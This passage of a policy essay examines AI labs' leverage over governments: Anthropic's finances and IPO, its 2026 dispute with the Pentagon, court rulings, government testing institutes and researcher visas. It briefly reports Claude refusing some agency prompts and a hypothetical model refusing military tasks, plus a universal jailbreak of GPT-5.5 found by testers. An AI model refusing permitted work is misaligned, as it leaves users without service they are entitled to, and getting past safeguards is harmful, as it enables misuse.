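Amazon and Google accepted shares without votes, but they still have leverage over Anthropic because they supply its computing power. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Google has committed up to $40 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services and about $114.5 billion on Google's over the next seven to ten years, which is about three times what each company has invested or may invest.

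Google also kept some control over its money. Nolan (2026) reports that Google paid $10 billion upfront and made the other $30 billion depend on milestones. Investors who give up votes can still protect themselves by paying in stages.

Anthropic's total contractual obligations came to $895.4 billion in early November, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. Its staff cost $4.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including stock, according to Hale. The obligations equal about 140 years of staff costs at that rate. Researchers who left to start a rival would have to persuade investors to pay again for a good part of the computing power those obligations cover.

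This dependence had weakened by late 2026. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, then raised much more from the offering. A lab with that much money can refuse an investor's demands for a while. But executives control the company's budget, so the cash strengthens them at least as much as the researchers who work for them.

### Retention since the listing

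Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. That day, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the worry that many employees would leave. Hill.com estimates that about 600 employees each held shares worth more than $100 million and about 2,800 held more than $10 million, enough that most of them never need to work again.

Anthropic employees could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day and another 35% after the company's annual results in early 2027, with more to follow in stages. The co-founders can't sell most of their stock for a year, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. These limits do little to keep anyone in their job, because they also apply to former employees, as the schedule in Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* shows. Someone who resigns keeps their vested shares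 and can sell them on much the same dates. Only unvested shares give employees a reason to stay, and early employees are likely to have the fewest of these relative to their wealth.

There was no sign of an exodus by early December, but two weeks is too short to expect one. SignalFire reported 80% two-year retention in 2025, but that figure describes people who were still waiting for their payday. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described Anthropic losing some of its old allies in the AI safety movement, which is a different problem from losing staff. A better test will be whether researchers who joined before 2024 are still there at the end of 2027, when they will have had many chances to sell. If most of them stay, Amodei's claim that they care about the mission will look much stronger.

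## Whether the threat of resignations protects labs from governments

Researchers rich enough never to work again can afford to resign over a principle, which may protect a lab if a government tries to force it to do something they oppose. A government can take over data centres and replace executives, but jhallard points out that it can't make a researcher "show up and sprint 80 hours a week". If the best people leave or stop trying, the government ends up with a worse lab than it wanted.

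### When force defeats itself

This argument depends on which parts of a lab's value a government can seize, and jhallard considers the options. Officials could give a lab's chips to an obedient rival, which would know how to use them, though moving data centre capacity would take weeks. They could also hand over code and training data, but these may not suit the rival's systems, and much of the most valuable know-how is tacit. Regulation can slow a disobedient lab but rarely improves an obedient one. Officials can also pressure researchers through their visas. If they want obedience from a lab already at the frontier, they have to control the company itself, and that is when resignations do the most damage.

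Whether the threat of resignations deters a government depends on how likely officials think the resignations are. Suppose a lab's model is worth 80 to a government with the lab's restrictions and 100 without them. If officials force the lab to drop the restrictions and its best people leave, the model will soon be worth only 50. On average, the government then gains by forcing the lab as long as the chance of losing those people is below 40%.

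Now suppose a rival offers a model worth 90 with no restrictions. Officials do better by coercing the lab than by switching to the rival only if the chance of losing the researchers is below 20%. If the chance is higher, they will leave the lab alone and buy from the rival, so the threat of resignations protects the lab from coercion but doesn't get officials to accept its terms.

Staff can also strengthen a lab's position by limiting what its executives can agree to. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator who can't concede can refuse more credibly than one who can. One of his examples is a house buyer who makes a binding bet with a third party that he won't pay more than a certain price. Once the seller knows about the bet, holding out for more is pointless. A chief executive whose researchers would quit over a contract is in a similar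 position when refusing it.

This works only if the other side knows about the constraint and believes it. If both sides bind themselves to incompatible positions, they can lose a deal that each would have preferred to no deal.

### jhallard's scenario

jhallard's scenario takes the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon and extends it into something close to nationalisation. The essay says that "the specifics are invented" but that the mechanisms are real.

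| What happens in the scenario | How much is conjecture |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon uses its legal powers to get an existing model without restrictions, and the model falls behind within a quarter | the demand and the legal threat were real, but the forced handover is invented |
| It gets the newest model, which refuses some military tasks because of its training | invented, though Claude did refuse some prompts at a health agency in 2025 |
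| It forces the lab to retrain the model | invented, and legally untested |
| Staff work less hard, and the retraining takes twice as long as usual | conjecture, and hard for outsiders to observe |
| Three or four senior people leave within a month, probably starting with safety researchers | conjecture |
| Investors take fright, and the lab struggles to pay for the computing power it has ordered | conjecture, and it didn't happen to Anthropic in 2026 |
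| The government guarantees the lab's commitments in return for board seats and more classified work | conjecture |
| More staff and customers leave, and the frontier moves elsewhere | conjecture |

The last five steps make up the argument that coercing a lab would destroy what the government wants from it. If each step had a 70% chance of happening once the previous one had happened, the chance of all five would be 17%. The departures also look too small to do this much damage by themselves, since OpenAI stayed at the frontier after losing Sutskever and Murati. In the scenario, a few resignations lead to a collapse only because investors lose confidence.

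But much less than a collapse might deter a government. jhallard puts the American lead over Chinese labs at about seven months in early 2026, so a delay of half a year at the leading American lab could use up most of it. This would matter for cyberwarfare, where small advantages in intelligence add up quickly. For many other military purposes, reliability matters more than having the newest model, so officials could accept the delay.

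### The demand for "all lawful uses"

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began with a contract that had worked well for both sides. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of what followed.

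In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written for. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

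On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5pm on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

By then both sides had taken public positions that were hard to back down from. In January Hegseth had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI, so an exception for Anthropic would have broken his own policy. Amodei had published an essay calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and on 26 February he announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The talks failed, as one would expect from Schelling's argument. The next day,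 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

The court's account of the negotiations includes no warning that researchers would resign. Anthropic based its arguments on Claude's limitations and on its founders' purpose in creating the company. Staff may still have restricted what Amodei could accept, since Curi reported that researchers had complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal. But Amodei had publicly defended the same two limits himself, so outsiders can't tell whether his staff constrained him.

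### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Using the Defense Production Act would have tested jhallard's argument much better than the designation did, because it would have forced Anthropic to work for the Pentagon instead of shutting it out. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that the act's main section lets the president move government orders to the front of the queue, which is routine. It also lets him make companies accept contracts and decide how they allocate goods and services. The government used the allocation power to ration metals during the Korean War but has barely used it since, so its limits are largely untested.

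Rozenshtein distinguishes two demands that Hegseth might have made. The first would have been for the existing Claude without the contractual limits. The government could have argued that it was ordering the same product on different terms, and Anthropic would have replied that the limits were part of the product. Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad wording slightly favours the government here. The second would have been for Anthropic to retrain Claude, which is closer to ordering a new product. The regulations normally let companies reject orders for things they don't supply, and compelled retraining might also violate the company's freedom of speech.

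Researchers could have resisted only the demand to retrain Claude. The act lets the president prioritize contracts but excludes employment contracts, so he could have ordered Anthropic to retrain the model but couldn't have ordered a particular researcher to stay and do it. Dropping the limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude would have required no research, because they existed only in the contract. Anthropic also couldn't see how the Pentagon was using the model. A walkout would have hurt the Pentagon only later, when it wanted a better version.

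Rozenshtein also argued that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behaviour. It didn't, and Hegseth chose the designation instead. He may have worried about losing the researchers, but the legal doubts could explain his choice just as well. It would also have been awkward to call a company essential to national defence while calling it a threat to national security.

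### The letter and the brief

While Anthropic was negotiating, employees of Google and OpenAI tried to stop the Pentagon from using their companies as substitutes. Their open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urged both companies to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. It said the government was "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in", according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. If every frontier lab had refused, the Pentagon would have had no comparable model to switch to, but xAI had agreed to classified work earlier that week.

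Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 200 signatures on 27 February. Engadget counted over 450, almost 400 of them from Google, and about half the signers were anonymous. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* reports that more than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to Jeff Dean, then the company's chief scientist, asking for the same limits on Gemini.

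The 2026 open letter was a much weaker threat than the one OpenAI's board faced in 2023, when nearly all the staff said they might leave for Microsoft. The letter asked executives to refuse but didn't threaten resignations, and most of OpenAI's staff hadn't signed it. OpenAI made its deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, before most of the signers had added their names. Nearly 900 people had signed by 10 March (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*).

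After Anthropic sued, 38 employees of rival labs, including Dean, filed a brief supporting it. They argued that punishing a leading American lab would harm the country's competitiveness and discourage experts from discussing the risks of AI. Judge Rita Lin cited the brief when she found that the government's actions would discourage people from speaking out. But the government hadn't disputed that point, so Anthropic probably didn't need the brief to win it.

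### OpenAI's contract

On the day of Hegseth's deadline, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. OpenAI struck its deal with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order and an all-staff meeting, according to Goldman (2026) in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*. Altman later admitted the "optics don't look good", according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*.

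The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", the kind of wording Anthropic had rejected. But OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists other protections. The company supplies its models only through the cloud, with its own safety systems running, and doesn't install them on devices that might control weapons. It says it can check for itself that the Pentagon respects its red lines, which The Decoder lists as no domestic mass surveillance, no autonomous weapons and no automated high-risk decisions.

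The public wording doesn't show whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's arrangement would restrain the Pentagon more, though Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater". Anthropic's terms banned two uses, but the company had no way to enforce the ban. OpenAI accepted a general permission, which leaves a lot to the government's reading of the law, but it claimed stronger technical controls and kept the ability to monitor what its models do.

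Either way, the deal made Anthropic's refusal less effective, because it gave Hegseth another leading model the same day. OpenAI's staff could have hurt the company by resigning over the deal, and at least one person did resign. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics since November 2024, left on 7 March. In a statement that Fortune (2026) quotes, she said AI had an important role in national security, but that surveillance without judicial oversight and killing without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got".

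Kalinowski was senior, but her expertise was in hardware, so she wasn't a top researcher in the sense used here. One public resignation after a letter with hundreds of signatures suggests that most of the signers disliked the deal but not enough to quit. Some people may have left quietly or stopped working late, as in jhallard's scenario, and that would be hard to see from outside OpenAI. But the deal survived, and OpenAI remained at the frontier.

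### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and on 9 March Anthropic challenged him in two courts. The courts reached opposite results on largely the same facts:

| | California district court, 27 August | Washington appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | a defence procurement law dating from 2010 | a supply chain security law of 2018 |
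| Who has to pose the risk | an "adversary" | "any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | to punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | struck down the designation, along with the orders barring agencies and military contractors from dealing with Anthropic | upheld Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon contracts |

In the August ruling, Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's freedom of speech and its right to a fair process. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo, and most of its technical claims had been discredited. The memo warned of hidden "backdoors", but Anthropic couldn't access, alter or shut down Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, the Pentagon's lead negotiator, Emil Michael, told Amodei in an email about the contract that "we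 are very close here". Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. But she said the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI supplier.

The appeals court ruled two to one against Anthropic. The majority worried that overly restricted models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority thought Claude's training could limit what the Pentagon could do even if Anthropic did nothing further to the model. The dissenting judge thought the 2018 law also required malicious intent.

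Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two incidents behind the majority's view. Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had questioned the use of its technology in a military operation. Lin's account makes both look less serious. The agency was using a commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to the operation.

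The majority's concern is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's contract. A supplier that runs its own live safety checks could interrupt an operation too, perhaps more easily than one that hands over a finished model. The Pentagon evidently trusted OpenAI more or valued its agreement to the general wording.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three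 major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by early December.

### What protected Anthropic

Anthropic kept its two restrictions and lost its business with the Pentagon. The threat of resignations couldn't have prevented that loss, because it only works against a government that wants the lab's continued help, and the Pentagon was ending the relationship anyway.

The courts did the most to limit the damage. Before Lin suspended the wider measures on 26 March, over 100 business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about the dispute. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had switched to a competing model for its work with the US drug regulator. Anthropic feared that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

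Anthropic could also afford to lose the Pentagon's money. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1% of the company's operating expenses in 2025. Hegseth's ban on dealing with military contractors endangered Anthropic's civilian business, which was worth far more. After Lin struck down that ban, investors put $81 billion into Anthropic's share offering in November despite the surviving exclusion.

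Users rallied behind Anthropic and pushed its Claude app above ChatGPT to the top of the App Store, The Decoder reported. But Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for taking the dispute to the public. She thought the record plausibly suggested that officials would have quietly made a deal after the punishment. If she is right, the public stand that made Amodei's refusal credible also made it more damaging to Anthropic.

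Researchers helped Anthropic less directly, by making models that the government still wanted. Trump's order gave the Pentagon up to six months to stop using Claude. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks had failed. In April, while officials elsewhere in the government were calling the company a danger, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying its newest model, Mythos, according to news reports that Lin cites. Mythos is unusually good at finding security flaws in software.

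This is evidence that a frontier model gives a lab some leverage, though the model depends on computing power as well as talent. That leverage didn't get Anthropic the terms it wanted. On 20 November Michael said the company was still "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "war activities".

### Project Maven and Google's return

Google's staff had more success in 2018, when the company was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage under Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a letter of protest, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

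The protest changed what Google did, but it didn't deprive the Pentagon of the technology. Nolan reports that Amazon and Microsoft took over the work. Google also had little to lose by giving up the contract, because the Pentagon was a small customer and keeping the contract risked offending many of the people who built Google's main products.

Google later returned to military work. In December 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In February 2025 it dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, and that December the Pentagon launched its GenAI.mil platform with Google's Gemini. By February 2026 the Pentagon was also discussing classified uses with Google.

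Since 2018, more technology companies had come to accept defence work, and Google had become less tolerant of protest. In 2024 it dismissed about 50 people after demonstrations against a contract with the Israeli government. The Pentagon only had to wait, because a policy that executives adopt to calm their staff can lapse once they worry less about resignations.

### Threats to leave the country

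A lab that dislikes a government's demands can also threaten to leave. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act, though he withdrew the remark within days. An American lab can close a service in a foreign market fairly easily, but it would find leaving the United States much harder.

Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the president could stop a lab from leaving without asking Congress. Moving AI chips abroad counts as an export even if the owner stays the same, and the president controls the rules for such exports. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act also lets the president freeze assets and block foreign transactions in response to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Executives who defied these orders could go to prison.

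A lab couldn't leave secretly either. Smugglers move chips in batches of a few thousand, but a frontier lab would have to move millions. It would also need to relocate hundreds or thousands of staff, and any bank or cloud company that helped would risk punishment. If the lab abandoned its American chips and started over abroad, the US government could press chip manufacturers not to supply it.

Researchers are much easier to move than data centres, and Redwood Research accepts that these measures probably wouldn't stop individuals from leaving with their own money. But it doubts that they could compete with labs still in the United States using only what they remember. Emigrating researchers could therefore hurt the lab they left without being able to rebuild it, unless a foreign company already had the computing power they needed.

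The weakest part of this argument is its political prediction, since no president has had to decide whether to block such a move. Courts might also object, as Lin did to the measures against Anthropic, but those measures had been in force for almost a month when she suspended them. A lab with frozen bank accounts might struggle to survive that long. The threat to leave the United States is therefore weak leverage. A threat to leave California for Texas would be more believable, because federal export controls wouldn't apply.

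### The government's case

The people responsible for a war may see a lab's freedom to refuse very differently. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed a brief supporting the government in the appeal. Its lawyer, Joel Thayer, accepted that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argued that it can't become embedded in military systems and also keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can't elect or remove Anthropic's researchers and executives as they can a president.

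Michael made a more practical argument. He told CNBC that the Pentagon's suppliers include weapons developers, so a model they can't use for that work is a problem throughout the supply chain. In the litigation, he said Anthropic had suggested that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its red lines. Anthropic seems to have meant this as a concession, but a commander could reasonably find it alarming.

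These are good reasons for the Pentagon to refuse Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else, but they don't justify ordering every military contractor to stop doing business with the company, even on civilian projects. Amodei also accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Anthropic claimed the right to limit what it sold, and a seller's limits ordinarily leave the buyer free to go elsewhere.

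The government's argument is stronger when it has no other supplier. If only one lab could supply a model that the military needed, that lab's terms of use would effectively become military policy. Having researchers who are impossible to replace would therefore give a lab more leverage over the government, but it would also give the government a better reason to limit the lab's freedom to refuse.

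Rozenshtein thinks Congress should set the rules for military AI, rather than the Pentagon or a company. If it had, Anthropic might have been willing to sell Claude without its own limits. But Congress hadn't legislated, and Michael and Amodei spent three months exchanging draft contract terms by email.

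## How governments recruit AI researchers and control their movement

A government that wants to set terms for a lab, by contract or by law, needs to know what the lab's models can do. Few people can find that out, and most of them could earn far more at a lab than in government.

### Public and private pay

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, pays its most senior technical staff £145,000 a year. Its September 2026 recruitment advert, *Misuse Red Team*, lists five pay levels, the lowest starting at £65,000. Ordinary civil service pay wouldn't reach the top level, where a "technical allowance" of £70,395 is added to a base salary of £74,605. The institute also pays 28.97% of base salary into a pension, about £21,600 a year at the top level.

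| Employer | Pay per year | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, top technical level (2026) | £145,000 | salary and allowance |
| OpenAI's British arm (2025) | £2.3 million on average | staff costs, all kinds of job |
| US government, top of the general scale (2025) | $195,200 | salary in Washington |
| OpenAI research scientists (2025) | $245,000 to $685,000 | base salary only |

OpenAI spent nearly 16 times as much on its average British employee as AISI pays its best-paid scientists. AISI's maximum is still £145,000, the same as in a 2025 advert copied in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*. Base pay at that level has since risen by £5,835, but the allowance has fallen by the same amount.

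AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that CAISI has to pay its scientists at least at the top grade of the government's general pay scale, which has a maximum of $195,200, as shown in the table. It argues that senior researchers need more, which the government can offer through special appointments. Epoch AI's figure for a superstar researcher's pay is $30 million a year, three times CAISI's entire funding from Congress.

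Governments don't need many top researchers to test models, because testing a model and extending what the best models can do are different jobs. Someone who is good at breaking safeguards may not know how to train a better model. But testers still need to know how frontier models work and where developers tend to make mistakes, and they learn that most easily at a lab.

### Two institutes

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026), that is almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. CAISI had about $15 million for the year, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year loan. The Institute for Progress estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including overheads, so $15 million would pay for about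 43 people, with nothing left for computing power.

The think tank estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for basic testing and $84 million for all its tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A House bill would provide only $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

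CAISI struggled to keep a director in 2026, and more money wouldn't have solved the problem. In April it recruited Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, but the White House forced him out after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials had just realised he used to work at Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence but still had no permanent head, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Nearly everyone who has built frontier models has worked for a frontier lab, so a government that distrusts people because of which lab they worked for rules out many of those it most needs.

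CAISI also stopped publishing its test results. In June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop. Not publishing makes recruitment harder. AISI advertises the chance to publish as a reason to accept lower pay, and CAISI can no longer credibly offer that.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has also had leadership changes. It describes Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director. But a team of 100 can cope with such changes more easily than a team less than a third of that size.

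### Taking the developer's word

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model would cost the country $30 billion, while blocking any model would cost $2 billion. A government that can't test the model expects to lose $3 billion by allowing it and $2 billion by blocking it, so it should block it. A government with a reliable test would block the model only if it was dangerous, which reduces the expected loss to $200 million. The ability to test is worth $1.8 billion for a single decision, more than 20 times the annual budget that the Institute for Progress proposes for CAISI. The government can't rely on the developer's assurance instead of a test if the developer would call the model safe either way.

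These numbers are invented, but officials do face such choices. The Institute for Progress says the federal government was unprepared for the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both able to carry out large cyberattacks. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks. Weeks after Anthropic released Mythos, the agency that defends America's critical infrastructure still had no access to it.

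A government that employs skilled testers may still be unable to verify a lab's safety claims. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak in six hours, a way around all of GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI couldn't properly test the final version. The public had to rely on OpenAI's word that the fix worked, even though the British government employed people capable of checking it.

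Officials can also ignore their own experts. The Trump administration imposed export controls on Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, apparently only days after CAISI tested the model. Transformer reports that the tests had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle between cabinet members, advisers and business leaders. A government needs skilled staff, full access and decision-makers who listen, and pay directly affects only the first.

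### Ways around the pay gap

AISI's technical allowance is the best-tested remedy for low government pay. AISI still pays far less than the labs, but it has attracted people who used to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They do useful work. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. Staff are drawn partly by access to unreleased models and to the prime minister's office, and they may also believe in the work or have made their money already. This shows that a government can hire good people for a fraction of market pay, but not that it could hire a thousand of them or the specific people it wanted.

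Governments can also recruit researchers for short stays, since someone who wouldn't give up a lab career may be willing to interrupt it for a year or two. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress that he wanted talented people to come for "tours of duty", FedScoop reported. AISI takes people on secondment, and CAISI accepts guest researchers, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. American agencies can also borrow staff from universities, non-profits and state governments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, but the law doesn't cover private companies, where most people with frontier experience work. The Institute for Progress regards such assignments as stopgaps.

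Researchers seconded from labs would bring fresher knowledge, but also a conflict of interest. A researcher with $10 million of unvested stock in a lab shouldn't judge that lab's models, and probably shouldn't judge its rivals' either. The US Army accepted a similar risk in June 2025, when it made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels in its reserve. They included Kevin Weil, OpenAI's product chief, and Bob McGrew, its former head of research.

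Governments can also pay outside evaluators, which can set their own salaries. CAISI has a research agreement with the non-profit OpenMined, according to NIST. But hiring outsiders doesn't give a government more access. The Associated Press points out that labs can restrict what independent evaluators see, or stop using them. A government without its own experts will also struggle to decide what to ask an evaluator or to notice a poor answer.

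### The Manhattan Project

Governments have sometimes recruited top scientists without outbidding other employers. From 1943 the United States gathered many of the world's best physicists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, to build an atomic bomb under J. Robert Oppenheimer. Los Alamos broadly aimed to match people's previous pay, so physicists from universities often earned less than technicians from industry.

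Several conditions made this possible, and most of them are missing now:

| Condition | Then | Now |
|---|---|---|
| A common purpose | many physicists feared that Germany would get the bomb first | AI researchers disagree about military work |
| Rival employers | no company sold anything based on nuclear fission | several labs offer stock worth millions |
| Equipment | only the government could pay for the uranium and plutonium plants | companies own most of the chips |
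| Pressure to serve | the military draft gave young scientists a reason to choose war research | no draft |
| Foreign scientists | refugees from fascism had few better places to go | top researchers can choose between countries |

Money is perhaps the biggest change since the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. Unvested stock options at Anthropic alone were worth more than that at the offering price, so compensating one lab's staff for leaving could cost more than the atomic bomb did. Congress could find that much money in a war, but it's hard to imagine it doing so in peacetime, when the government can buy the finished model instead.

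Physicists were scarce in 1943, which gave them leverage over the Army. The Army planned to make the scientists at Los Alamos officers, and Oppenheimer had agreed. Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher objected, and Bacher accepted his post with a letter that would also serve as his resignation if the laboratory became military. The Army dropped the plan, and the University of California ran the laboratory under contract. Once scientists had joined, though, very few left on principle. Joseph Rotblat, who resigned in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up on a bomb, is the only scientist known to have left the project on grounds of conscience. Most of the others stayed, although the threat of a German bomb had been the original reason for the work.

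The project also depended on foreigners whom the security services distrusted. In 1940 Army intelligence advised against giving secret work to Enrico Fermi, who had left fascist Italy, or the Hungarian-born Leo Szilard. Two years later both were central to building the first nuclear reactor. The same openness also let in Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team and passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

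Early computer weather forecasting is a closer match to peacetime AI research, because it needed both scarce scientists and scarce computers. *The First Compute Arms Race* (Yang, 2025) describes how Sweden brought the eminent meteorologist Carl-Gustaf Rossby back from the United States after the war, partly by creating a professorship for him. Rossby then brought in former colleagues as visiting fellows. When the State Department signalled tight export controls on American computers, Sweden built its own, and in 1954 it became the first country to run real-time computer forecasts. Japan had a very productive research group but little money. Its weather agency had no suitable computer until 1959, and almost a dozen of the group's graduate students left for careers at American universities.

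### American visas

The United States has recruited so many AI researchers from abroad that its labs now depend on them. Most top-tier AI researchers in the country were born elsewhere. Wired reported that six of the Transformer's eight inventors were born outside the United States. Mark Zuckerberg named 11 recruits when he announced Meta's superintelligence lab in 2025, and the New York Times reported that all 11 were immigrants, seven of them born in China. Many foreign-born researchers have become citizens or permanent residents, so the share who need a visa to stay is smaller than the share born abroad. jhallard says a "meaningful share" of lab staff hold visas but gives no figure, and the labs don't publish one.

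The two most important US visas for AI researchers are the H-1B and the O-1. The H-1B is for skilled workers with a job offer and normally lasts up to six years. Companies can get a combined total of only 85,000 new H-1Bs a year. The government used to choose among applicants at random, but now gives better odds to those with higher pay. The O-1, which has no annual limit or lottery, is for people of "extraordinary ability". Applicants need a major award or evidence on at least three of eight criteria, such as important original work, high pay or judging other people's research.

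On 19 September 2025 President Trump announced a $100,000 fee for certain H-1B petitions. Mondaq's *Presidential Proclamation Extends $100K H-1B Fee* (2026) explains that the fee applies mainly to people outside the United States, and not to people already in the country who are changing from another visa. A lab therefore pays the fee if it hires a foreign graduate from Toronto, but not if it hires the same person straight from Stanford.

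The fee has little effect on top researchers. Many of them qualify for an O-1 visa, which is exempt, and a lab that pays someone millions a year can afford the fee. It matters more for junior staff. At Anthropic, it would equal about three-quarters of the lowest base salary for technical jobs in the company's visa filings and 7% of the highest.

The changes to the H-1B may even have helped frontier labs. According to Hindustan Times' *$100,000 H-1B visa fee extended by another year* (2026), the largest outsourcing companies cut their registrations from 24,946 to 2,055, which leaves more visas for other employers. The White House attributes the drop to both the fee and the new selection system, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Employers paid about $70 million in fees for just over 700 petitions in the first year.

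The courts have since stopped the government from enforcing the $100,000 H-1B fee. A judge in Washington upheld the fee in December 2025, but in June 2026 a judge in Massachusetts ruled that it was a tax the president had no power to impose, according to National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government's Appeal Proceeds* (2026). Trump extended the fee for another year in September, and a judge in California blocked it again on 30 September. The government's appeals continued, but by late October the immigration service had begun approving some petitions without payment, according to Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump's $100,000 fee* (2026).

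A newer proposal would affect labs more. *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee requirement for another year* (Caldwell, 2026) describes a fee of about $103,000 on every petition that counts towards the annual limit. That would include petitions for foreign graduates of American universities, who would otherwise supply many of the labs' future top researchers. The administration also tried to limit foreign students to fixed stays of up to four years, but a judge struck down that rule on 16 November (*Court Vacates DHS Rule Setting Fixed Admission Periods*, National Law Review, 2026).

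### Steering people towards favoured firms

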